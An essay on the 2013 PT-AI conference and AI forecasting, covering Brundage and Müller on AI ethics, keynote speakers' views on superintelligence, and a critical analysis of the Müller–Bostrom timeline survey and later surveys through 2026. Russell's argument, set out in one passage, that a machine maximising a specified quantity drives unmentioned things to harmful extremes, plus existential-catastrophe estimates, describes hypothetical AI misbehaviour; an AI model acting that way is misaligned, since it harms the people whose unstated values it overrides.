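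In his conference abstract, Brundage asked researchers to choose their long-term goals on ethical grounds, to reflect on which applications they work on and how they divide their effort between theory and practice, and to engage with the communities their work may affect. In *Artificial Intelligence and Responsible Innovation* (2016), he kept the request for reflection but changed the other two, asking researchers to consider the social consequences of their design decisions and to find out what the public wants from AI and what it needs to know.

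The earlier wording bears more directly on AGI. Building a machine with general human abilities is about the largest long-term goal an AI researcher can choose, and a researcher asked to choose on ethical grounds could decide against it. Neither abstract mentions AGI or superintelligence, though the chapter cites work on both. The proposal suits a care robot better than AGI. A hospital can consult its patients about a care robot, but AGI might affect everyone, so there is no particular community to consult. One researcher's restraint also does little if others carry on.

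Brundage did connect the two subjects soon afterwards. *A conversation with Miles Brundage* (Beckstead 2014) records a call in which he and Nick Beckstead, a research fellow at FHI, discussed how responsible innovation relates to potential global catastrophes from AI and other technologies. Beckstead's colleague Daniel Dewey had recommended Brundage as someone who knew FHI's work well. Brundage later wrote a dissertation on AI governance, with Joanna Bryson on his committee. He later worked at FHI and then at OpenAI, where he advised on readiness for AGI until 2024.

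After the conference, Müller distinguished "small ethics" from "big ethics" in *New developments in the philosophy of AI* (Müller 2016), his opening chapter for the proceedings, which he dated February 2015. Small ethics covers surveillance, jobs, weapons, care and the effect of AI on how people see themselves, while big ethics is about any very large impact AI may have on society and humankind. By his definitions, Scheutz's talk was small ethics, the poll was big ethics, and Brundage's requests apply to both.

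In practice, the important difference was between problems with AI that people could already foresee in some detail and problems with a kind of machine that did not exist. Despite the names, the two groups did not divide cleanly by size, because weapons and unemployment can also affect a very large number of people. Seth Baum (2018) found the same split in *Reconciliation Between Factions Focused on Near-Term and Long-Term Artificial Intelligence*, called the two sides "presentists" and "futurists", and argued that their dispute was not the best focus of attention.

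Müller's chapter also describes how AI and cognitive science had drifted apart by 2015. He compares their earlier relationship to a marriage, with philosophy as best man, in which AI researchers built machines to test cognitive scientists' theories. Cognitive scientists no longer assumed that thinking is the processing of symbols by rules, and were becoming hard to tell apart from cognitive psychologists. AI researchers had solved many old problems, such as reading characters in everyday settings. Müller attributed this progress to faster computers, more data, steadily better algorithms and a focus on narrower tasks, rather than to any great new insight.

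Müller expected AI researchers to become more interested in philosophy, not less. He thought big ethics would bring back the old questions about what intelligence is and what machines can be, because nobody can say what a superintelligence might do without a view on them. Two days before the conference, Dennett wrote on Twitter that AI was "getting interesting again", and in 2014 the main American association of AI researchers invited Müller to speak on what was hot in the philosophy of AI.

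In *Risks of Artificial Intelligence*, the editorial to a book based on AGI-Impacts, Müller (2016) asks whether an agent can have goals if it cannot feel pleasure or pain. If goals require such feelings and machines have none, that would support his earlier suggestion that a superintelligence might have no goals. However, a machine might pursue a target very effectively, and do great damage on the way, whether or not philosophers call the target a goal.

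So the return to the classical questions is less inevitable than Müller suggested. Bostrom defines superintelligence by performance, which lets him leave those questions aside. Müller complained that Bostrom dismisses consciousness and mental content in a footnote of his 2014 book *Superintelligence* and never mentions embodied cognition. Müller's claim was doubtful as a prediction even when he made it, but it works better as advice to both sides. He thought the sceptic Hubert Dreyfus was right to mock people who treat every first step as progress towards the goal, like a monkey that climbs a tree on its way to the Moon. Bostrom was also right that past failures of prediction do not show that AI will never succeed.

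Müller's emphasis has since changed. In early 2026 he revised his Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy entry, *Ethics of Artificial Intelligence and Robotics*, and wrote that continued progress at the current rate would bring a change as fundamental as the industrial revolution. But he also argues that AI ethics should not be only about risk, partly because some harms are already happening and partly because people need a positive idea of the future they want.

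### What AGI might lack

Two contributed talks took up the older question of what keeps AI from reaching general intelligence. David Deutsch had argued in the magazine *Aeon* in 2012 that the obstacle was philosophical. He thought that a truly intelligent agent has to come up with new explanations of how the world works, and that AI researchers could not program this kind of creativity because they wrongly believed that people learn by extrapolating from what they have observed.

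In "Explaining Everything", David Davenport accepted the gist of Deutsch's argument, but not all of his vocabulary or his conclusion that the breakthrough was still to come. He compared Deutsch's views with those of Floridi, Mark Bickhard and others, and suggested that at least some of the missing insights already existed. If Davenport is right, AGI may be closer than Deutsch supposed, since researchers would have to find and use existing ideas rather than wait for new ones. But if Deutsch is right that all the insights are necessary, having only some of them would not be enough, because a single missing one would stop the project.

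Robin Zebrowski discussed strong AI, the project of building a machine that literally understands rather than one that only behaves as if it does. She argued that the project had made no significant progress, despite good neuroscience and better theories of mind, and that the extended mind hypothesis offered a reason to rethink the whole approach. If human thinking takes place partly in notebooks, tools and surroundings, researchers who try to reproduce what happens inside the head are copying only part of a mind.

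Wheeler's keynote that morning contained a good reply to Zebrowski's argument. An engineer who already accepts that thinking depends heavily on its surroundings may give a robot a notebook and teach it to write things down. It is hard to see what the engineer should do differently if the notebook is strictly part of the robot's mind. Zebrowski needs an example where this stronger claim leads to a different machine, but her abstract does not give one, and she has no chapter in the proceedings.

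According to Müller's encyclopedia entry, later machine-learning systems, with more data and computing power, often went from about a tenth of human performance on a task to better than human within a few years. Their designers did not first settle where the mind ends or what an explanation is. This progress counts against the idea that AI could not advance without rethinking such questions, though someone who defines strong AI by understanding can still deny that performance is evidence of it.

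### The speakers on superintelligence

None of the eight keynote abstracts mentions superintelligence. Bringsjord came closest, writing that he hoped to predict how people will interact with increasingly intelligent machines. But several keynote speakers wrote about superintelligence elsewhere and disagreed sharply.

Russell was the most worried. In May 2014, eight months after the conference, he joined Stephen Hawking and two other physicists in a newspaper article warning that people were not taking the risks of AI seriously enough. That November, in a comment for Edge, he argued that a machine maximising some quantity will often push everything left out of its instructions to an extreme if doing so helps even slightly. People may then lose something they care about but forgot to mention. A machine that is very good at getting what its designers specified could cause this without being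 conscious or hostile. In his 2019 book *Human Compatible*, Russell proposed building machines that are uncertain about what people want and have to learn it from how people behave.

The year before the conference, Bringsjord had criticized belief in an intelligence explosion in "Belief in the Singularity is Fideistic" (2012), written with Alexander Bringsjord and Paul Bello, who had a poster at PT-AI. They compared this belief to belief in miracles and called it fideistic, meaning that it is held on faith, without evidence or argument to support it. They argued that nobody had given adequate grounds for expecting an explosion, but did not conclude that one will never happen. Their criticism mostly doesn't affect Russell's argument, because a badly instructed machine could be dangerous without any explosion.

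Floridi was more sceptical. In essays of 2015 and 2016, he criticised both the people who expect superintelligent machines and those who claim that true AI is provably impossible. He thought true AI was logically possible, but so implausible that worrying about it distracted people from real problems, such as how they themselves use the technology. His Oxford keynote, on how people adapt the world to suit machines, helps to explain why AI's successes did not impress him. By 2023 he was describing AI as agency without intelligence. In doing so he conceded quite a lot to Russell, who worries about what a machine does, regardless of what it is called.

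Mark Bishop doubted that machines would ever become superintelligent. In his contribution to the book from AGI-Impacts, he argued that they will lack consciousness, understanding and insight, and that people should worry instead about dangers they know are coming, such as military AI. His argument depends on the premise that a machine without these capacities cannot outperform people in all areas, and the success of machine learning has made that premise much harder to defend.

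Dennett thought the danger lay in the machines' lack of understanding. In a 2015 essay for Edge, he called the Singularity an urban legend and said the real risk was that people would hand authority to machines far less competent than they seemed. His concern grew after language models arrived, though it still did not depend on superintelligence. In *The Atlantic* in 2023, a year before his death, he called for a ban on "counterfeit people", programs that pass for human, because he thought they could destroy the trust that a free society depends on.

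Shanahan took the possibility seriously without predicting when or whether it would happen. In "Satori Before Singularity" (2012), he asked what a mind better than a human one would be like, and suggested that it might not divide the world into a self and everything else, as humans do. His 2015 book *The Technological Singularity* surveys ways to build human-level AI and what might follow, including existential risk. He warned readers not to assume that such a machine would have human motives. He has since urged similar caution about language models, advising people to be careful with words like "believes" and to think of a chatbot as playing a role.

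Shanahan's keynote also bears on the disagreement with Bishop. If a brain handles relevance through the same integration that makes it conscious, as Shanahan proposed in Oxford, then engineers who build a generally intelligent machine on that plan may also make it conscious. Solving the frame problem would then also remove Bishop's obstacle. But an engineer might still find a way to handle relevance without consciousness, and then we could learn little from either man's theory about how capable machines can become.

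## The survey of experts on when human-level AI would arrive

The eight keynote speakers disagreed about superintelligence, but they were too few to show what most researchers thought. Müller presented a poll of far more people, and *Future Progress in Artificial Intelligence* (Müller and Bostrom 2016) gives the full results. The experts' combined estimates gave a 50% chance that machines could do most human jobs by 2040, and a 90% chance by 2075. A copy of the chapter posted online in August 2025 contains no new data.

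### High-level machine intelligence

Müller and Bostrom asked about "high-level machine intelligence" (HLMI), meaning a machine that can do "most human professions at least as well as a typical human". They coined the term because they thought the existing ones would put people off. "Human-level intelligence" is hard to define, while "singularity" or "artificial general intelligence" would have linked the questionnaire to a particular camp. Asking what a machine can do also avoided the question of whether intelligence can be measured on a single scale.

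They later conceded that they should have explained what they meant by "most". Suppose 60 out of 100 professions are desk jobs, but only 40% of workers have desk jobs. A machine that could do every desk job but no other job could carry out most professions, but not the work that most people do.

The attempt at neutral wording only partly succeeded. The questionnaire's title included "artificial intelligence", one of the terms it was meant to avoid. The most-cited researchers also learned from their invitation that the results would go into Bostrom's book *Superintelligence: Paths, Dangers, Strategies*, so they could guess what worried him.

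Respondents answered four main questions. They first chose the research approaches that might contribute most to HLMI, partly so that they would think about what it would take before giving a date. They then gave the years by which they saw a 10%, 50% and 90% chance of HLMI, assuming that science continued without major disruption. For the last two questions, they were to assume that HLMI will exist at some point. They estimated how likely it was that machines would greatly surpass every human in most professions within two years of HLMI, and within 30 years. Finally, they assigned probabilities totalling 100% to five possible outcomes for humanity, from "extremely good" to "extremely bad (existential catastrophe)".

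| Group | Members | Date | Responses |
|---|---|---|---|
| PT-AI | Participants in the 2011 conference in Thessaloniki | November 2012 | 43 of 88 (49%) |
| AGI | Participants in AGI-Impacts and the main AGI meeting | December 2012 | 72 of 111 (65%) |
| EETN | Members of the Greek Association for Artificial Intelligence | April 2013 | 26 of 250 (10%) |
| TOP100 | The 100 most-cited living authors in AI | May 2013 | 29 of 100 (29%) |
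| All | | | 170 of 549 (31%) |

Müller and Bostrom drew the PT-AI group from the 2011 conference, so it does not represent the audience in Oxford. People who belonged to more than one group received one questionnaire, but their answers counted once in each group, so the 170 responses probably came from fewer than 170 people. The home discipline was computer science in 107 of the responses and philosophy in 20.

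### The results

The table gives each group's median answers. The median is the middle answer, with half of the others below it and half above.

| Group | 10% chance of HLMI | 50% chance | 90% chance | Superintelligence within 2 years of HLMI | Within 30 years |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| PT-AI | 2023 | 2048 | 2080 | 10% | 60% |
| AGI | 2022 | 2040 | 2065 | 15% | 90% |
| EETN | 2020 | 2050 | 2093 | 5% | 55% |
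| TOP100 | 2024 | 2050 | 2070 | 5% | 50% |
| All | 2022 | 2040 | 2075 | 10% | 75% |

The average date for a 50% chance of human-level AI was 2081, far later than the median of 2040. Respondents could choose any year up to 5000, and changing one of 170 answers from 2050 to 5000 would raise the average by 17 years without moving the median.

AGI attendees supplied 42% of the responses, which strongly affects the overall figures. The overall date for an even chance of HLMI is the same as theirs, while the other three groups gave 2048 or 2050. Their influence was larger on the superintelligence question, where the overall median was a 75% chance within 30 years of HLMI and the other groups gave 50% to 60%. The median respondent among the most-cited researchers thought superintelligence in that period was as likely as not, which is weaker than the chapter's summary that "experts" expect it.

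Müller and Bostrom also left out everyone who ticked "never" instead of choosing a year. This hardly matters for the 50% date, for which only seven people ticked it, but 28 did for the 90% date. If the other 142 respondents all gave a year, counting those 28 as later than any year moves the median to about the 60th percentile of the dated answers. The median for a 90% chance is then probably later than 2075, but the published tables don't show by how much. They put the raw data on the conference website so that readers could check such things, but PT-AI's results page now has only a reference to the chapter.

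For the outcomes, they reported average probabilities, in per cent:

| Group | Extremely good | On balance good | Roughly neutral | On balance bad | Extremely bad |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| PT-AI | 17 | 24 | 23 | 17 | 18 |
| AGI | 28 | 25 | 12 | 12 | 24 |
| EETN | 31 | 30 | 20 | 13 | 6 |
| TOP100 | 20 | 40 | 19 | 13 | 8 |
| All | 24 | 28 | 17 | 13 | 18 |

The average probabilities of the two bad outcomes add up to 31% overall. Müller wrote in his introduction to the proceedings that 30% of the experts think the outcome will be bad, but this treats an average probability as a share of the experts. If ten experts each see a 31% chance of a bad outcome, the average is 31% even though all ten think a bad outcome is unlikely.

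The PT-AI and AGI groups put the probability of bad outcomes at about 36% on average, against about 20% for the other two groups. Müller and Bostrom describe this as a difference between "theoretical" and "technical" groups. That description is odd, because they also write that the vast majority of AGI attendees do technical work. Another possible explanation is that the more worried groups had attended conferences that Müller helped to organise, and many of the AGI attendees had been at a conference about risk about ten days earlier.

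Every group's average probability of an existential catastrophe, even the Greek association's 6%, was above the 3% that Müller considered enough to justify research. These probabilities assume that HLMI will exist, but most respondents thought that very likely. The bigger weakness is that the averages summarize opinions and don't measure the risk itself.

Respondents could choose as many research approaches as they liked. Cognitive science came first with 47.9%, followed by integrated cognitive architectures and algorithms from computational neuroscience, both with 42.0%. Artificial neural networks (39.6%), faster hardware (37.3%) and large datasets (35.5%) ranked fourth, fifth and sixth. Today's leading models combine these three, since they are neural networks that companies train on very large datasets with fast hardware. In the AGI group, 46% chose whole brain emulation, while nobody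 in the TOP100 group did.

Another 17.8%, or about 30 people, chose "no method will ever contribute to this aim". Taken literally, this answer means HLMI will never exist, but only two people ticked "never" for a 10% chance. The others must have meant something weaker or skipped the question about dates.

### Dreyfus and the people who did not answer

Hubert Dreyfus, a keynote speaker at the 2011 conference, refused to take part. He told Müller and Bostrom that the questionnaire was biased and "a waste of time", and that talk of imminent superintelligence ignored the failure of all work in AI.

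The charge of bias is partly unfair, because respondents could answer that HLMI would never exist, and the invitation asked people to reply especially if they thought the exercise misguided. But Dreyfus had a point, since someone who thinks the idea is confused has little reason to answer two questions that begin by assuming HLMI will exist. The sample would therefore lean towards people who take HLMI seriously.

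Müller and Bostrom tested this by picking 28 people at random who had not replied, 11 from the PT-AI group and 17 from the TOP100, and urging them by personal email to respond. Three did. The two from the TOP100 gave human-level AI an even chance of arriving by about 2025, which was 25 years earlier than their group's median. The one from the PT-AI group gave a date later than that group's median but earlier than its average. Müller and Bostrom concluded that they had found no support for the worry, but admitted that the sample was too small for confidence. The three who answered are also the wrong sample, because the people most like Dreyfus would be among the 25 who still did not answer.

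About 15 of the 29 TOP100 respondents gave 2050 or earlier as the date by which HLMI had an even chance of arriving. The total for all 100 could be anywhere from about 15, if the 71 who did not respond would all have given a later date or "never", to about 86, if they would all have given 2050 or earlier. Both extremes are unlikely, but they cannot be ruled out from the responses alone.

An older poll also suggests that the results depend on who is asked and how the question is worded. At a 2006 conference for AI's fiftieth anniversary, 41% of 123 participants said that machines would never simulate every aspect of human intelligence, and another 41% said it would take more than 50 years. In Müller and Bostrom's poll, only 4.1% ticked "never" for a 50% chance of HLMI. The earlier question was about a more demanding standard, though, so the wording probably explains some of the difference.

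### Etzioni's counter-survey

Oren Etzioni, the head of the Allen Institute for AI, thought Bostrom relied on the wrong experts, so in 2016 he ran his own poll. AI Impacts' *Etzioni 2016 survey* reports that the main American association of AI researchers asked 193 of its fellows when "we will achieve Superintelligence", using Bostrom's definition. Of the 80 who answered, none chose the next 10 years, 7.5% chose 10 to 25 years, 67.5% chose more than 25 years and 25% chose "never". Etzioni announced that experts did not see superintelligent AI as a threat to humanity.

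Russell was annoyed. He and Allan Dafoe, a political scientist then at Yale, replied in MIT Technology Review with *Yes, We Are Worried About the Existential Risk of Artificial Intelligence*. They pointed out that Etzioni had not asked anyone about a threat, whereas Müller and Bostrom had. More than half of the TOP100 respondents had put at least a 15% chance on a bad outcome. Russell had answered "more than 25 years" in Etzioni's poll and was still worried. Bostrom thought the medians in his own survey gave too little weight to late dates.

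The two sets of dates are also compatible. The TOP100 group gave HLMI a 50% chance of arriving by 2050, which was 34 years away in 2016, and superintelligence a 50% chance of following within 30 years. People with those views would have chosen "more than 25 years" in Etzioni's poll.

Dafoe and Russell, who compared AI to climate change, were right that a distant danger can still need early work. But they passed over Etzioni's most interesting result, the quarter of respondents who said "never". Instead, they joked that he could have written a headline about 75% of experts thinking superintelligence inevitable, although expecting something to happen is not the same as thinking it inevitable. Etzioni's categories were also very broad, since "more than 25 years" covers both 2045 and 3000. In *The Beginner's Guide to the A.I. Apocalypse, 2016 Edition* (Carmichael 2016), Etzioni accepted that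 malevolent AI was reasonable to think about over 50 or 100 years, so by then the disagreement was mostly about urgency.

### From Bostrom's book to later surveys

Bostrom reported the poll in the first chapter of *Superintelligence* in 2014. According to *Superintelligence Reading Group 2*, an online guide to that part of the book, he gave reasons to expect such forecasts to be inaccurate and concluded only that the prospect of human-level AI deserves attention. AI Impacts' *Müller and Bostrom AI Progress Poll* quotes the book's term as "human-level machine intelligence", which has the same initials as the questionnaire's term but uses wording that Müller and Bostrom had tried to avoid. Both web pages also list the overall medians, 2022, 2040 and 2075, as the TOP100 group's dates. The group's correct dates are 2024, 2050 and 2070.

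Luke Muehlhauser, then director of the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, used the TOP100 results in the World Economic Forum's *Two mistakes about the threat from artificial intelligence* (2014). He warned readers not to rely on them too heavily, because AI scientists are experts at building systems, not at long-term forecasting. Trend models usually do better than experts, but he doubted that they would help here, since HLMI also depended on breakthroughs in algorithms that nobody could predict. Like Bostrom, he expected HLMI later than the scientists did. He argued for starting work on safety because it might take decades.

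Müller and Bostrom hoped that someone would repeat their questionnaire, but the larger surveys that followed used different definitions. In 2016, Katja Grace of the research group AI Impacts and her colleagues asked about machines that can do every task better and more cheaply than human workers. 352 researchers answered, as Alexander recounts in *Through a Glass Darkly*, and they forecast an even chance of such machines by 2061. *When Will AI Exceed Human Performance?* (2017), the paper on that survey, reports that respondents from Asia expected them in 30 years and North Americans in 74. Seniority and citations did not predict people's answers, which suggests that choosing the 100 most-cited authors did not produce unusually early or late dates.

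Grace's team repeated the survey in 2022 and 2023. *Thousands of AI Authors on the Future of AI* (Grace, Sandkühler and colleagues, 2025) reports the answers of 2,778 researchers to the 2023 survey. The date for an even chance that machines could do every task had moved from 2060 to 2047 in just over a year, during which OpenAI launched ChatGPT. Another part of the same sample was asked when machines would be able to do every occupation, and gave 2116. The two dates should be close, because an occupation is made up of tasks, and the team could not explain the gap of nearly 70 years.

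They also found that the answers depended on how the question was asked. Half of the respondents named the years for fixed probabilities, as Müller and Bostrom's respondents had, and put the even chance 17 years away. The other half gave probabilities for fixed years, and their answers put it 34 years away. Müller and Bostrom used only the first form, so their dates might have been noticeably later with the second.

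The 2023 respondents gave a median chance of 60% that machines would be vastly better than humans in all professions within 30 years of HLMI. Their average probability for an extremely bad outcome was 9%, down from 14% in 2022. In Müller and Bostrom's survey, the TOP100 group had given 50% and 8%, closer to the 2023 results than that survey's overall figures of 75% and 18%.

The most recent of these forecasts is in the Forecasting Research Institute's *Experts and Superforecasters Update Their AI Timelines* (2026), which surveyed a panel in April and May 2026. The median expert gave an 80% chance that most of the panel would agree before 2100 that AGI exists. If that happens, the experts' median date for the agreement was 2050, while superforecasters, people with strong records of prediction, gave 2047.

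| Survey | What machines must be able to do | Date for a 50% chance |
|---|---|---|
| Müller and Bostrom, 2012–13 | Most professions, as well as a typical human | 2040 |
| Grace and colleagues, 2023 | Every task, better and more cheaply than human workers | 2047 |
| Grace and colleagues, 2023 | Every occupation, better and more cheaply than human workers | 2116 |
| Forecasting Research Institute, 2026 | Nearly all the useful non-physical work in every mainly non-physical occupation, better than a professional at the 90th percentile and at no more than five times the cost | 2050, if it happens before 2100 |

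Müller and Bostrom set the lowest standard of performance, so their date should be the earliest even if experts had not changed their minds. The 2026 forecast also leaves out the 20% chance that AGI does not arrive this century. With that included, the chance of AGI by 2050 is about 40%, and it reaches 50% some years later. The dates 2040, 2047 and 2050 are therefore not evidence of a trend towards later forecasts. Specialists mix up the definitions too. *Artificial General Intelligence Forecasting and Scenario Analysis* (2026), a review of the field, attaches Müller and Bostrom's definition of HLMI to the dates from Grace's survey.

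### The forecasts and AI in 2026

Nobody can yet say whether 2040 was a good forecast. A straight line between the overall median forecasts, a 10% chance of HLMI by 2022 and a 50% chance by 2040, gives about a 19% chance by 2026, so by those forecasts its arrival now would be only mildly surprising.

Recent forecasts have mostly underestimated AI progress, rather than overestimating it as early critics feared. Todd (2026), in *Recent AI progress wasn't overhyped. Almost everyone underestimated it*, scored forecasts against 18 months of progress and found that AI experts had expected too little and superforecasters even less. The main exception was the leaders of AI companies, who were only slightly too optimistic.

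The 2026 panel had the same problem within weeks. Its members forecast the longest software task that AI could complete 80% of the time by the end of the year, measured by how long the task takes a human expert. The experts' median was 3.4 hours, up from 1.5 hours when the survey opened. Before the survey closed, the evaluation group METR had measured 3 hours and 6 minutes for a model from Anthropic. This is a reason to take earlier dates for AGI seriously, though it doesn't show that the panel's date is also wrong, since AGI covers far more than software. In November, Croxton (2026) reported in *‘I was seriously wrong’* that some experts thought superintelligent AI might arrive as soon as 2027.

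Whether HLMI has already arrived depends partly on the definition. In September 2026, Jensen Huang, the head of the chipmaker Nvidia, announced that "AGI has arrived", referring to OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra. According to Forrester's *AGI Has Arrived, But It's Just Barely Competent*, the AI critic Gary Marcus replied within hours that Huang had given no evidence or definitions. Müller and Bostrom did define HLMI, but they left "most professions" vague, and its meaning now matters a great deal. Models that work through a computer are closest to HLMI if the phrase means most entries on a list full of desk jobs, and much further away if it means the work that most people do, because nursing, building and cooking also need a body.

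Researchers' attitudes to the speed of progress seem to have changed more clearly than their predicted dates. In 2023, 35% of respondents to Grace and colleagues' survey said that slower progress would make them more optimistic about humanity's future, while 39% preferred faster progress. *AI researchers sound alarm over self-improving systems and catastrophic risk* (Sandle, 2026) reported in November on a newer survey, in which more than half of the researchers wanted to slow or stop the development of the most advanced AI systems. The two surveys asked different questions, so the size of the change is uncertain.
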